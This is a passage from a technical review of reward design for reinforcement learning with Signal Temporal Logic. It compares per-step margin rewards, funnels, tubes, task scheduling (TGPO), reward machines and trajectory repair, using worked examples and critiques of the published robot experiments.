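Many STL methods give up the guarantee and use the learner's margin at each step as the reward. The return then sums the margins, whereas "always" takes their minimum, so large margins at some steps can offset a violation at another.

Suppose a robot must cross a room in ten steps without touching anything. If it follows the wall, its margin is 1 at every step. If it goes through the middle, its margin is 3 at every step except one, where it clips a pillar and the margin is −0.5. The table gives the undiscounted total under several rewards. When the reward is the change in the worst margin so far, the first step earns its full margin.

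| Reward | Along the wall | Through the middle, clipping the pillar at step 5 | Through the middle, clipping the pillar at step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, paid once at the end | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Margin at each step | 10 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Worst margin in the last 3 steps | 10 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Worst margin so far | 10 | 9 | 19.5 |
| Change in the worst margin so far | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
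| Log-sum-exp reward, β = 10 | −0.0005 | −148 | −148 |
| Margin at each step, capped at 1 | 10 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

A learner rewarded with its margin at each step gets a higher total reward by hitting the pillar than by avoiding it. Using the worst margin over a window as the reward counts the violation several times, but this makes avoiding the pillar more rewarding only if the window is long and the violation comes early.

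Rewarding the change in robustness at each step, as Krsmanović and Finkbeiner do, avoids the problem when there is no discounting, because the changes add up to the final robustness. Adding potential-based shaping to a final robustness reward also avoids it. The log-sum-exp reward of Aksaray and colleagues avoids it if β is large enough. A cap works for "always" if some policy can reach the cap at every step, because only trajectories that keep at least that margin throughout earn the maximum.

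### Robustness over a sliding window

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (2019), objected that a single robustness value for the whole episode rewards every state in it equally. They cut the trajectory into short slices and evaluate the formula within each slice. For a task of the form "always φ" or "eventually φ", with no time limit on the outer operator, the reward at time t is

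r(t) = robustness of φ at t, computed from the samples between t and the end of the slice

The inner formula φ can contain further temporal operators, but the reward is the same whether the outer operator is "always" or "eventually". If φ has no temporal operators, r(t) is the margin at time t, which is the reward that favours hitting the pillar.

They first tested the method on the cart and pole, with slices of 15 samples. The usual reward lets the cart drift slowly until the episode runs out, so their formula also required the cart's speed to eventually drop below 0.01. Early in training, the learner with the STL reward kept the pole up longer than the learner with the usual reward. However, this test used a scoring rule with sums and products of values between 0 and 1, so it is weak evidence about rewards built from minimums and maximums.

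The second test did use standard robustness. A simulated quadrotor had to get within 5 centimetres of a goal within 5 seconds while turning slowly. Each slice held 100 samples, or half a second of flight, so each reward covered only a tenth of the time allowed for reaching the goal. The learner improved faster than one with a hand-tuned reward, but Balakrishnan and Deshmukh plot each learner's own reward on a normalised scale, which doesn't show which policy flew better. The 5-centimetre tolerance also limits robustness to at most 0.05, so even an excellent policy would score near zero.

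### Funnels

A funnel sets a minimum margin that rises over time. The robot may be far from its goal at first, but its margin must be positive by the deadline.

In 2019, Varnai and Dimarogonas, in *Prescribed Performance Control Guided Policy Improvement for Satisfying Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, used funnels to guide exploration, not as a reward. A feedback controller pushes the robot in the direction that raises its margin, and pushes harder as the margin nears the funnel's lower edge. The learner then tries random corrections to that controller. As in their later work on robustness measures, it minimises a cost C plus a penalty when robustness is below a required ρ_min:

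C + λ(ρ_min − ρ)³

The weight λ grows during training. The method covers "always", "eventually" and "eventually always" requirements joined by "and", but not "or". It also requires knowing how the control inputs affect the robot's motion.

In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a small goal quickly without hitting an obstacle, with ρ_min = 0.05. Over 30 noisy runs, the policy with funnel guidance had a robustness of 0.054 ± 0.018, while a policy with ordinary feedback had 0.104 ± 0.070. If the ± values are standard deviations, the guided policy's margin is smaller but more reliable, at three standard deviations above zero compared with one and a half for the other.

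In a harder test with two ground robots and a drone, the guided learner ended with a robustness of 0.02, exactly the required margin. The learner with ordinary feedback ended at −0.04, just short of zero, although a satisfying policy existed. Varnai and Dimarogonas could not tune that learner to satisfy the task at a reasonable cost. They show only one sample solution for each method.

Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, moved the funnel into the reward. Let ρ(s) be the margin of the non-temporal part of the formula in state s, and ρ_max the largest margin possible. The reward is

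r(t) = ρ(s) − ( ρ_max − w(t) ), where w(t) = (w₀ − w_∞) exp(−lt) + w_∞

The part in brackets is the margin the funnel requires at time t. It starts at the lowest possible value, and the designer chooses l so that the required margin reaches zero when an "always" window opens, or at a chosen moment within an "eventually" window. The policy needs only the current state and the time, not the history. The method covers the same temporal operators as Varnai and Dimarogonas's and also allows "or" between predicates. It does not cover "until" or patrol tasks.

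The margin the funnel requires does not depend on what the robot does. In an episode of fixed length, subtracting it changes every trajectory's total reward by the same amount, so **the funnel does not change which policy is best**. The learner still maximises a sum of margins and would still clip the pillar.

The funnel does affect the objective when time windows overlap, because the reward is then the smallest of several funnel rewards. As printed, the algorithm for this case also caps the reward at zero. The cap stops large margins from making up for violations, but it also means the learner gains nothing from exceeding the required margin.

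Saxena and colleagues nevertheless found that a simulated wheeled robot learned its task with the funnel but not without it. The robot had to stay in one circle during one period and in another circle later. If the episodes had a fixed length, the funnel must have helped by changing how learning progressed, perhaps through the scale of the rewards. If episodes could end early, removing the funnel would also have changed the objective, because rewards far from the goal become negative and the robot gains by ending the episode. The comparison shows only one trajectory for each reward, which is too little to tell these explanations apart.

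They also compared the funnel with the flags of Venkataraman and colleagues on a task of staying within 1 unit of a point. The funnel policy had a robustness of 0.938, close to the maximum of 1, while the flag policy had 0.102. Training took about 237 minutes for both. The flag method rewarded only satisfaction, so the learner had no reason to move closer to the centre and stopped at a small margin when a much larger one was available. This is a single comparison, and the task suits the funnel reward because standing at the centre maximises both the sum of the margins and the smallest margin.

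In another test, the robot had to stay between 0 and 10 or between 40 and 50, and it learned to go to the middle of one of these regions. Both regions have a maximum margin of 5, so the test doesn't show whether the learner would leave a narrow region for a wider one. It would have trouble doing so in the two-route example, because the reward falls at the first step to the left. Moving from 0 to −1 puts the robot 5 units from the nearest goal instead of 4.

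### Tubes

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, reward the robot for staying inside a moving region of its state space, called a spatiotemporal tube. Separate software constructs the tube before training, so that every trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the formula. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius R(t), the reward is

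r(t) = k( R(t) − ‖x(t) − c(t)‖ )

For a box-shaped tube, the reward is the sum of the distances to the nearer wall in each dimension of the state, each multiplied by a chosen weight. In principle this covers all STL formulas, including those with "until" and nested operators, because the reward depends only on the tube.

In the two-route example, a tube that leads left would remove the local maximum at 4. A robot waiting there would soon be far outside the tube, and every step to the left would raise its reward. The learner would no longer have to find the better route, because whoever builds the tube chooses the route. If they choose the route to the right, the learner will follow it.

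The reward is still a sum, so a robot can make up for leaving the tube at one moment by staying near its centre at others. In a box-shaped tube, it can also be 0.5 outside in one dimension and 2 inside in another, and still receive a reward of 1.5 when the weights are 1. The trade-off doesn't arise if the robot can follow the centre exactly, but its motors and dynamics may not allow that.

Jagabathula and colleagues tested three simulated systems:

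- A wheeled robot had to stay in one region from 15 to 20 seconds and reach another between 33 and 35 seconds, while avoiding obstacles. Building the tube took about a minute, and training took about an hour.
- A cart had to swing its pole upright within 5 seconds, then move to two regions in turn while balancing it. This took about 25 seconds for the tube and 15 minutes for training.
- A spacecraft had to pass through one of two regions and then reach a third. The learned controller respected its limit of 700 newton-metres, while an earlier controller based on a formula exceeded it.

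The cart briefly left its tube between 10 and 12 seconds, exactly when it had to be in the first region. Leaving the tube doesn't always violate the formula, and Jagabathula and colleagues describe the task as satisfied. But the guarantee covers only trajectories that stay inside the tube, and training doesn't ensure that they do. Jagabathula and colleagues also don't report success rates or robustness values for the experiments, so we can't tell how large the margins were.

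### Gaits for a four-legged robot

Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) tested windowed rewards on a larger problem, walking robots, in *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*. They trained a simulated version of Google's Barkour robot to follow speed commands with an appropriate gait. The robot had to walk at up to 0.7 metres per second, trot at up to 1.7, and bound at higher speeds. A bounding robot lands on its two front legs together, then on its two hind legs.

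They wrote STL requirements for safety, speed tracking and gait, and set the thresholds from 50 reference trajectories per gait. At each step, they computed robustness over the last 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds, and combined the values in each group into a smooth minimum μ. The reward is

r = w₁ tanh(μ_safety) + w₂ tanh(μ_tracking) + w₃ tanh(μ_gait) − w₄ × torque effort

The tanh function keeps each group's value between −1 and 1, which limits how far a large margin in one group can make up for a failure in another but doesn't prevent it altogether. The smooth minimum is a weighted average, so it can also be positive when one requirement fails.

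They compared this reward with three others: one using STL requirements written by the language model GPT-5.5, the robot's standard hand-tuned reward, and Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward code directly. The table shows how many of 20 runs at each speed kept the average speed within 15% of the command:

| Commanded speed (metres per second) | STL written by hand | STL written by GPT-5.5 | Hand-tuned reward | Text2Reward |
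|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 1.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.9 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.1 | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the policy trained with hand-written STL used the intended gait at every speed. The policy trained with the hand-tuned reward reached the target speed of 1.9 metres per second but did not bound. The STL policy used more energy per metre than the hand-tuned policy at low speeds, about twice as much at 0.3 metres per second, but less at 1.6 and above. Atasever and colleagues judged the gaits from videos and did not report robustness, so the experiment can't show whether any policy stalled near zero robustness.

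The length of the window mattered more for gait than for speed. With a window of 1 step, every run matched the commanded speed, but the robot did not consistently use the right gait. Windows of 10 steps or more produced the right gait. No single length worked well when the robot had to change gait during a run. Changes from trotting to bounding succeeded in 50–90% of runs with a 10-step window and in at most 30% with a 20-step window. Changes from bounding to trotting succeeded in at most 10% of runs with a 10-step window and in 85–100% with a 20-step window. The policy receives only the last 15 steps of sensor history, so with windows longer than that, its reward depends partly on events it can no longer observe.

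A follow-up by Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, also trained policies without prescribing a gait. When the requirements came from GPT-5.5, the robot matched every commanded speed in every run, but always with a bound-like gait. Even at 0.3 metres per second, its legs moved rapidly and its body bounced. The formula did not rule this out, so a larger margin on it would not necessarily have corrected the gait.

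## Does splitting the task into stages help?

A tube fixes both the route and the timing before training starts. Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization (TGPO), a method by Meng and colleagues, sets the timing during training. It splits an STL formula into regions to reach and conditions to keep, then searches for good times to reach the regions while training a policy to meet those times.

### From a formula to a schedule

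Suppose a robot on a line starts at 0 and can move up to 1 unit per step for 20 steps. It must eventually visit region A, from 3 to 5, and eventually visit region B, from −5 to −3. Let a(t) be its margin in A at time t, and b(t) its margin in B. The robustness is the left-hand side of this identity:

min( max over t of a(t), max over s of b(s) ) = max over t and s of min( a(t), b(s) )

The right-hand side separates the outer problem of choosing a time for each region from the inner problem of being in A and in B at those times. Once the times are fixed, the inner problem has no maximum over time, so a reward can refer to a definite region and deadline. A rule such as "always avoid C" remains a condition to check at every step. "φ until ψ" becomes a time for ψ and the condition that φ holds before then.

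Some schedules are better than others. If the robot visits A first, the best margin it can have at both scheduled times is

min( 1, t_A − 3, (t_B − t_A − 6)/2 )

The first term, 1, is the margin at the centre of a region. The second is how far inside the edge of A the robot can get by time t_A. The third comes from the trip between the regions, which takes 6 steps from edge to edge plus 2 for each unit of depth.

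| Time for A | Time for B | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 9 | −1 |

Of the 441 possible schedules, counting both orders, 156 can satisfy the formula, and 46 of those cannot give a margin above zero. A robot that follows the schedule (3, 9) perfectly scores 0 at the scheduled times, and moving either time by one step doesn't raise the score. Splitting the task can therefore create a zero-robustness local optimum in the schedule. However, searching over two whole numbers is much easier than searching over the weights of a neural network.

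### How TGPO trains

Each round of training has four steps:

1. **Choose schedules.** TGPO picks a batch of 512 schedules, each with one time for every region to reach.
2. **Run the policy.** The policy receives the robot's state, the schedule, the current time step, and flags that record which regions it has reached and whether it has broken a condition.
3. **Give rewards.** The learner is rewarded according to its distance from the current region, for completing a stage and for completing the task. It pays a penalty for breaking a safety condition.
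4. **Update.** Proximal policy optimization adjusts the policy and the critic, a second network that estimates the return from a given starting state and schedule.

The critic also helps choose the next schedules through Metropolis–Hastings sampling. Each search starts from a random schedule and tries moving one time by one step. It accepts any change that doesn't lower the critic's estimate. If the estimate falls by d, it accepts the change with probability exp(−d), which is 37% for a fall of 1 and 0.7% for a fall of 5. Because it accepts ties and some losses, it can move away from a schedule like (3, 9). TGPO runs 512 of these searches for 500 steps each and takes the schedule with the highest estimate from each.

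About 40% of each batch comes from this search, another 10% comes from a list of past schedules that produced high robustness, and the rest is random. On a simple simulated system, random schedules alone gave a success rate of 80%, using only the critic's choices or only the list gave between 54% and 61%, and combining all three sources gave 89%. Meng and colleagues attribute the lower rates without random schedules to short-sighted exploration early in training. The policy trains on the schedules that the critic already rates highly, gets better at those, and so raises the critic's estimates for them further.

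The critic can also be wrong after training. Meng and colleagues compared its estimates with the actual robustness of 4,096 random schedules per task. Higher estimates usually went with higher robustness, but on one task some schedules had high estimates and low robustness.

In one test, a four-legged robot had to visit two regions within 160 steps while avoiding an obstacle. The critic gave low values to schedules that set the visits too early or too close together. This left two groups of promising schedules, one for each order of visits, and the same policy could carry out schedules from either group.

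### Which parts of the method matter?

Meng and colleagues tested the method with parts removed on their simplest system, a point that moves in a plane at a velocity the policy sets. The table shows average success over ten tasks, with seven random seeds for each.

| Added to the state | Reward terms | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Time and flags | Robustness only | 11.73% |
| Time and flags | Robustness, safety | 46.85% |
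| Time and flags | Robustness, safety, progress | 49.80% |
| Time and flags | Robustness, safety, distance | 84.59% |
| Time only | Robustness, safety, distance | 47.51% |
| Neither | Robustness, safety, distance | 11.43% |
| Time and flags | All terms | 88.99% |

A learner with the schedule and the flags but only a robustness reward nearly always failed. Adding the distance reward helped most. The schedule is useful largely because it always specifies which region comes next, which makes a distance reward possible. The last gain, from 84.59% to 88.99%, is smaller than the variation between seeds and could be due to chance.

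The flags were nearly as important as the distance reward. Meng and colleagues report that the flags had an effect of 41.48 percentage points, but that figure compares the full method with a version that lacks both the flags and the progress reward. When the reward is kept the same, removing the flags lowers performance by about 37 points.

A distance reward brings back the risks of reward shaping. Zheng and colleagues warn that local progress may not complete the task, for example when an obstacle stands between the robot and its next region. A brief safety violation might also increase the total reward if it helps the robot reach a region, because on the point system completing a stage has a weight of 20 and breaking a safety condition has a weight of −3.

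### How TGPO compares with other methods

The main comparison covered five simulated systems, with ten tasks each. On the point system, TGPO succeeded in 87.53% of tests, and the best alternative, the paper's version of the τ-MDP, succeeded in 84.11%. The gap was much larger on harder systems. TGPO succeeded in 86.46% of tests on a quadrotor and 61.57% on the four-legged robot, where most of the other methods stayed below 10%. On the four-legged robot, every method only chose waypoints, and a policy trained beforehand handled the walking.

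The test conditions favoured the alternatives. Meng and colleagues gave each alternative ten attempts from each of 512 starting states and kept the attempt with the highest robustness. They gave TGPO one attempt per state, with a schedule chosen by its critic. A policy that succeeds 17% of the time succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts about 84% of the time, so the τ-MDP learner's success rate with one attempt could be anywhere from about 17% to 84%.

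TGPO also kept a high success rate on the point system when Meng and colleagues lengthened the simpler tasks to as many as 1,000 steps. The τ-MDP, flag-based and recurrent learners got much worse. An evolutionary search and a method that differentiates smoothed robustness maintained their success rates, although neither splits the task into stages.

The other methods' success rates levelled off early in training, but success rates alone don't show whether the failed policies stopped improving at zero robustness or at some other value.

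### Formulas that resist scheduling

Meng and colleagues list three limits of TGPO, besides the lack of any guarantee that it finds the best policy:

- **Disjunctions.** A schedule settles when to act, not which option to choose. In the two-route example, the formula becomes "at time t, be at 4 or above, or at −6 or below". A reward based on distance to the nearest goal would still send the robot right, to the local maximum at 4. A designer could train one policy per option, but the number of combinations grows quickly.
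- **"Always eventually" formulas.** A robot that must return to a region at least once every 10 steps needs about ten visit times for a 100-step task, and a task with no end needs infinitely many.
- **The number of times.** The experiments used at most five time variables. With 100 possible values each, five times already make 10 billion schedules.

### Reward machines

Another way to split a task is to fix the order of the stages but not their times. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) describes a reward machine as a finite-state machine that specifies the reward. For "visit A, then B", it needs three states: nothing done, A done, and both done. Events such as entering A move the machine from one state to the next, and each move can give a reward. The policy takes the machine's state as input along with the robot's, so its actions can depend on the current stage.

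*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which proposed these machines, trains a policy for every stage at once. If the robot reaches B before A, the learner can still use that experience to learn what to do once A is done. When the learned values are stored in tables rather than neural networks, this form of Q-learning converges to an optimal policy. The paper contrasts it with hierarchical methods, which may not converge to an optimal policy, partly because a policy trained only to finish its own stage may leave the robot in a bad position for the next.

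Ordinary reward machines have no clock. A designer can count steps with a chain of extra states, but longer deadlines need longer chains. In *About Time*, Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) add clocks so that a reward can depend on the time between events. The learner also chooses how long to wait before each action. In one of their examples, two runs take the same actions and wait for the same total time, but the penalty for waiting is 1 per step in one place and 4 in another. With a discount factor of 0.9, the run that waits where the penalty is lower has a return of 6.4, and the other has a return of 5.1. Designers write these machines by hand and don't use robustness in them.

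### Two ways to combine reward machines with STL

In 2026, two groups combined reward machines with STL in nearly opposite ways. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, build the reward machine by hand and use STL formulas as its events. Bozkurt and colleagues derive the whole machine from one STL formula.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues need to know whether a formula holds before they have all of an episode's data, so their software computes a lower and an upper bound on the formula's final robustness. An event occurs when either bound crosses a threshold. They recommend short formulas for events because the bounds on long ones give little information until the episode is almost over.

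In the first test, a simulated agent had to pick up a key and open a door on grids from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12, with five training runs per size. With the machine, the average reward was at least 0.95 at every size. On the 12 × 12 grid, it was 0.98, compared with 0.20 for the standard reward for opening the door. The averages and standard deviations imply that each run with the standard reward either succeeded or earned nothing. One of the five runs succeeded on the 12 × 12 grid, two on the 11 × 11 grid, and only one on the 6 × 6 grid.

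Their second test shows a learner stuck in a local optimum that its reward machine created. A cart had to move left to region A, then right to region B, and stay there, all while balancing a pole. It received a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 in B. Some of the ten training runs ended with a policy that reached A and stayed on the left, which received about 800 per episode, while successful policies received about 3,000.

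Gómez Ruiz and colleagues then wrote an STL formula for being stuck, which holds if the cart spends 300 consecutive steps on the left-hand side, starting between steps 100 and 200. A second machine ends the episode when this formula holds. With it, all ten runs reached about 3,000. The formula cannot hold before step 400 of a 500-step episode, so a stuck cart loses only a little, at most 100 steps at 2 each. But it can avoid the loss by crossing the centre, which takes it halfway to B. This remedy requires the designer to recognise the bad policy and describe it in advance.

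Bozkurt and colleagues' method doesn't require the designer to list the stages. Their automaton splits into copies when the formula imposes several requirements at once, and each copy has its own clock. For example, a formula might require a robot to eventually reach the region from 3 to 5 and, whenever it leaves, return within 1 time unit. Each departure starts a new copy with its clock at zero, while the original continues to check for further departures.

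The method assumes a random disturbance on each predicate, so a robot near the edge of the region counts as partly inside and partly outside. In the worked example, a robot at 3.1 counts as 60% inside. The other 40% counts as a departure, half of which goes to a new copy with its own deadline. The reward at each step is 0.1 times the total share in accepting locations, so it falls from 0.1 to 0.08. Two steps later, 10% of the total has missed its deadline and can no longer add to the reward.

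The experiments used a cart-pole, three simulated robot arms and a robotic hand, with five random seeds and 400,000 training steps each. The task required a position to rise above 3, later fall below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. A harder version also required a return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit. The comparison learners received robustness at every step and used either a recurrent network or a list of 5, 50 or 500 recent values as memory.

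On the easier version, learners using the automaton quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100%. They beat the comparison learners on every system except one arm, where the comparison learners were competitive. On the harder version, the comparison learners did much worse, while the automaton learners still reached or approached 100%. The experiment changed the memory and the reward together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The comparison learners also maximised a sum of robustness values over the episode, which can favour the wrong policy even with perfect memory.

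The theoretical guarantee applies only when the return is exactly 1, which requires the automaton to be in accepting locations at every step. A robot that needs time to reach its first region cannot achieve that, so the guarantee never covers such tasks. The memory also holds a limited number of entries (50 in the experiments), and once it is full, any new duty counts as failed.

### Distance through an automaton

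A reward machine that gives reward only when events occur doesn't guide the learner between them. Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, write the task as an automaton whose transitions have numerical conditions such as x ≥ 4. The learner gets a fixed reward when the automaton accepts. Potential-based shaping guides it before then, using the distance to the next region and the distances between the regions after that.

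They compared this distance potential with the acceptance reward alone and with an earlier potential that counts only the automaton steps left to the goal. All the tests used Q-learning on grids, with five seeds. When the agent had to visit three regions in order on a 25 × 25 grid, only the distance potential led to useful learning within 50,000 training iterations. The other two rewards gave the agent no guidance until it happened to reach a region.

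Another task let the agent visit either A, B and D in turn, or only C and D. The second option has fewer steps in the automaton, but walls made it much harder to follow. The step-counting potential drew the agent towards C, and the agent rarely succeeded. The distance potential and the plain acceptance reward both did well. Shaping of this kind doesn't change which policies are best, so the agent trained with step counting could in principle have recovered with enough training. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute step counting's poor results on a patrol task to the same kind of misdirection, which steered the agent into local maxima.

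Their own potential has a similar weakness, because it ignores walls and margins. In the two-route example, it first points the robot toward the nearer goal, on the right. If the automaton accepts a position of exactly 4, the robot gets the full reward there despite having no margin.

### Stages that end at the edge of a region

Splitting a task can lead to low robustness even when there is only one route. Suppose the robot on the line must visit A and then B, and the first stage ends as soon as it enters A. Going past 3, the near edge of A, only delays the reward for B, so a learner that discounts future rewards turns back there. It then finishes at −3, the near edge of B, having completed both stages as fast as possible but with a robustness of zero.

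One remedy is to make the stage harder to complete. In Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' machines, the designer can set an event's threshold above zero. If entering A counts only once its robustness reaches 0.5, the robot has to go to 3.5.

The disturbance in Bozkurt and colleagues' method has a similar effect. In their experiments, a robot exactly at the edge of a target region made no progress, and the share of the remaining progress it made at each step rose to 100% at a margin of 1. A robot can partly make up for a small margin by staying in the region longer. At a margin of 0.1, each step adds 10% of the remaining progress, for a total of 88% after 20 steps.

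They also trained a version without the disturbance, in which only crossing the boundary counted. It satisfied the formulas about as often but usually with lower robustness, which suggests that rewards for completing stages lead to thinner margins unless the reward accounts for the margin. But they set negative robustness values to zero before averaging, so an average near zero could come from policies that barely succeeded or from policies that failed badly.

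## How does trajectory repair help a learner?

Even with shaped rewards and stages, the learner must still find a route by trial and error. Demonstrations, which are recorded attempts at the task by a person or another controller, can show it a route. But many demonstrations fail, for example by cutting through a forbidden area or stopping short of a goal.

*Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) ranks imperfect demonstrations by evaluating each one against STL formulas, and uses the results to build a reward. On grid worlds and standard simulated control tasks, this worked better than maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations alone. But a ranking can only compare routes that somebody has tried. If every demonstration in the two-route example goes right, the best one stops at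 4 and scores 0.

Trajectory repair instead changes a failed demonstration until it satisfies the requirement.

### Repair as an optimisation problem

*Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schirmer, Schitz and colleagues, 2025) looks for a trajectory that satisfies the specification, obeys a model of how the system moves, and stays as close as possible to the original. Closeness is usually measured by adding up the changes to every state variable at every moment. The motion model and the predicates are linear, and the controls have limits. The repaired trajectory has the same length as the original, so a trajectory that failed only because the robot ran out of time may have no repair.

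If a formula joins predicates only with "and" and "always", each predicate must hold at known times. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality, and the whole problem is a linear program, which solvers can handle quickly even when it is large.

"Or" breaks this. Positions 4 and −6 both satisfy "x ≥ 4 or x ≤ −6", but −1, halfway between them, does not. Linear inequalities cannot describe such a set, because if two points satisfy them, every point in between does too. The usual solution is to add a variable z that must be either 0 or 1. For a robot that can move between −7 and 5, the "or" becomes:

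x ≥ 4 − 11(1 − z)

x ≤ −6 + 11z

Setting z = 1 forces the robot to 4 or above, and setting z = 0 forces it to −6 or below. "Eventually" is an "or" over time, so it requires choosing a moment. In two dimensions, even "always stay out of this rectangle" requires a choice at every moment, because the robot can be left of the rectangle, right of it, above it or below it. These choices make the problem a mixed-integer linear program, and the solution time can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory.

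Schirmer and colleagues avoid the integer variables by choosing in advance which predicates must hold and when. They call each such choice a landmark: a set of predicates at fixed times, such as "x ≥ 4 at time 5", that is enough to satisfy the specification. Finding a repair for a fixed landmark takes only a linear program. Their method ranks candidate landmarks by robustness, starting with those that the original trajectory came closest to satisfying. It solves one linear program per candidate and keeps the repair with the lowest objective value so far.

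### A repair by hand

Suppose the robot in the two-route example can move at most 1 unit per step and has seven steps. It must always keep x ≤ 4 and eventually reach x ≥ 4 or x ≤ −6. In the demonstration, its positions are 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so it misses the right-hand goal by 1 and scores −1.

There are 16 candidate landmarks, one for each goal at each of the eight times. The table shows some of them. In the last row, every predicate must hold with a margin of 0.5.

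| Landmark | Its value in the demonstration | Nearest repair | Total change | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right goal at time 3 | −1 | none: the robot can only reach 3 by then | | |
| Right goal at time 4 | −1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Left goal at time 6 | −9 | 0, −1, −2, −3, −4, −5, −6, −5 | 44 | 0 |
| Left goal at time 7 | −9 | 0, 0, −1, −2, −3, −4, −5, −6 | 39 | 0 |
| Left goal at time 7, margin 0.5 | −9 | 0, −0.5, −1.5, −2.5, −3.5, −4.5, −5.5, −6.5 | 42.5 | 0.5 |

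The nearest repair changes one position by one unit, which produces the zero-robustness local optimum at 4. The left-hand route requires at least 39 times as much change, and it ranks last because the demonstration was moving away from that goal. With a required margin of 0.5, the nearest repair goes left, because the right-hand route would require the robot to reach 4.5 without ever going above 3.5, which is impossible.

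The zero in the second row is not a coincidence. Suppose the nearest repair of a failed demonstration had a positive margin. We could then move it slightly back towards the original. This would make it closer to the original while keeping the margin positive, and it would still obey the motion model as long as the original did, because the model is linear. So it could not have been the nearest repair. **If a failed demonstration obeys the motion model, its nearest repair has a robustness of exactly zero.** (The argument does not apply to grids, where small changes are impossible.)

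Including robustness in the objective can also provide a margin. Schirmer and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot that had to search for fruit while avoiding a forbidden area. They gave robustness a weight of 0.99 and the total change a weight of 0.01. The repaired path stayed further from the forbidden area than the nearest repair did, but took 21 seconds to compute instead of 6. With the same weights, the robot in the hand-worked example would go left, all the way to −7.

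### Temporal behavior trees

Schirmer and colleagues write their specifications as temporal behavior trees, which combine STL formulas into larger tasks. A tree can contain four kinds of node:

- A **leaf** holds an STL formula.
- A **sequence** cuts the trajectory in two. The part before the cut must satisfy one subtree, and the part after it must satisfy the next.
- A **parallel** node requires at least a set number of its subtrees to hold over the same stretch of the trajectory.
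- A **fallback** requires at least one of its subtrees to hold from some moment onwards.

Robustness works as it does in STL, with a minimum over conditions that must all hold and a maximum over alternatives, including the choice of where to cut the trajectory. Calculating it therefore also shows which part of the trajectory belongs to which step of the task.

This greatly reduces the computation needed for repair. In one test, a drone had to fly to a point diagonally behind a ship, hold its position for five seconds, move above the deck with its heading aligned, and land. The recorded flight lasted 126 seconds and narrowly failed three of the four steps. Repairing the failed segments first, and including neighbouring segments only when a change affected them, took about 30 seconds on a version thinned to 1,014 samples. An integer program for the whole tree ran out of memory. A sequence can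 begin and end anywhere, so the program needs a 0-or-1 variable for each pair of start and end times, or about a million for every predicate and node. With landmarks, Schirmer and colleagues repaired the full recording of more than 25,000 samples in 362 seconds.

### From repaired demonstrations to a reward

Puranic, Baras and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, use these repairs to train policies. They collect 50 demonstrations for a task, repair the ones that violate the tree, and pool all the positions that the resulting trajectories pass through. If d is the robot's distance from the nearest of these positions, they define two potentials:

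proximity potential = exp(−d)

safety potential = −1 if d is more than a threshold ε, and 0 otherwise

The potential F is a weighted sum of proximity and safety. At each step, the learner receives a reward based on the tree's robustness, which a monitor computes during the episode, plus potential-based shaping from F. In the navigation tests, the weights were 0.4 for proximity and 0.2 for safety, so F was 0.4 on a repaired path and close to −0.2 far from it.

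The potentials use only positions, so the robot that learns can steer differently from the one in the repair model. Puranic and colleagues repaired navigation trajectories using a model of a car that only drives forwards, then trained robots that steer in other ways.

But F has the same value at every position on a repaired path, so it can guide the robot to the path but not along it. The robustness reward has to provide the direction of travel. F is also nearly flat far from the path. With these weights, moving from 5 units away to 4 raises it by less than 0.005.

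### Three experiments

In a 10 × 10 grid world, an agent had to reach a goal and stay there without hitting obstacles. The demonstrations came from a partly trained agent, and each repair took less than a second. Proximal policy optimization learned faster and reached a higher final performance with the repair-based reward than with a sparse reward, and the gap was widest on larger maps.

In the other two tasks, simulated robots drove to goals among 20 hazards, with new positions for the robots, goals and obstacles in every episode. The comparison learner used a dense reward designed by experts. Puranic and colleagues tested the trained policies over 100 episodes:

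| Task | Success, both methods | Cost of hitting or entering hazards |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, one goal | 100% | similar |
| Two robots, two goals | 100% | 47% lower with repair |

Success here seems to mean reaching the goals, not satisfying the whole specification. Both methods still led the robot into hazards, although the specification requires it to avoid them at all times. Some layouts may also have left the robot no clear path.

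None of the experiments shows how much the repairs contributed. The repair-based learner had both a robustness reward and the potentials, while the comparison learner had neither. Puranic and colleagues did not test the robustness reward alone, or potentials built from the unrepaired demonstrations.

### Can a repaired path free a stuck learner?

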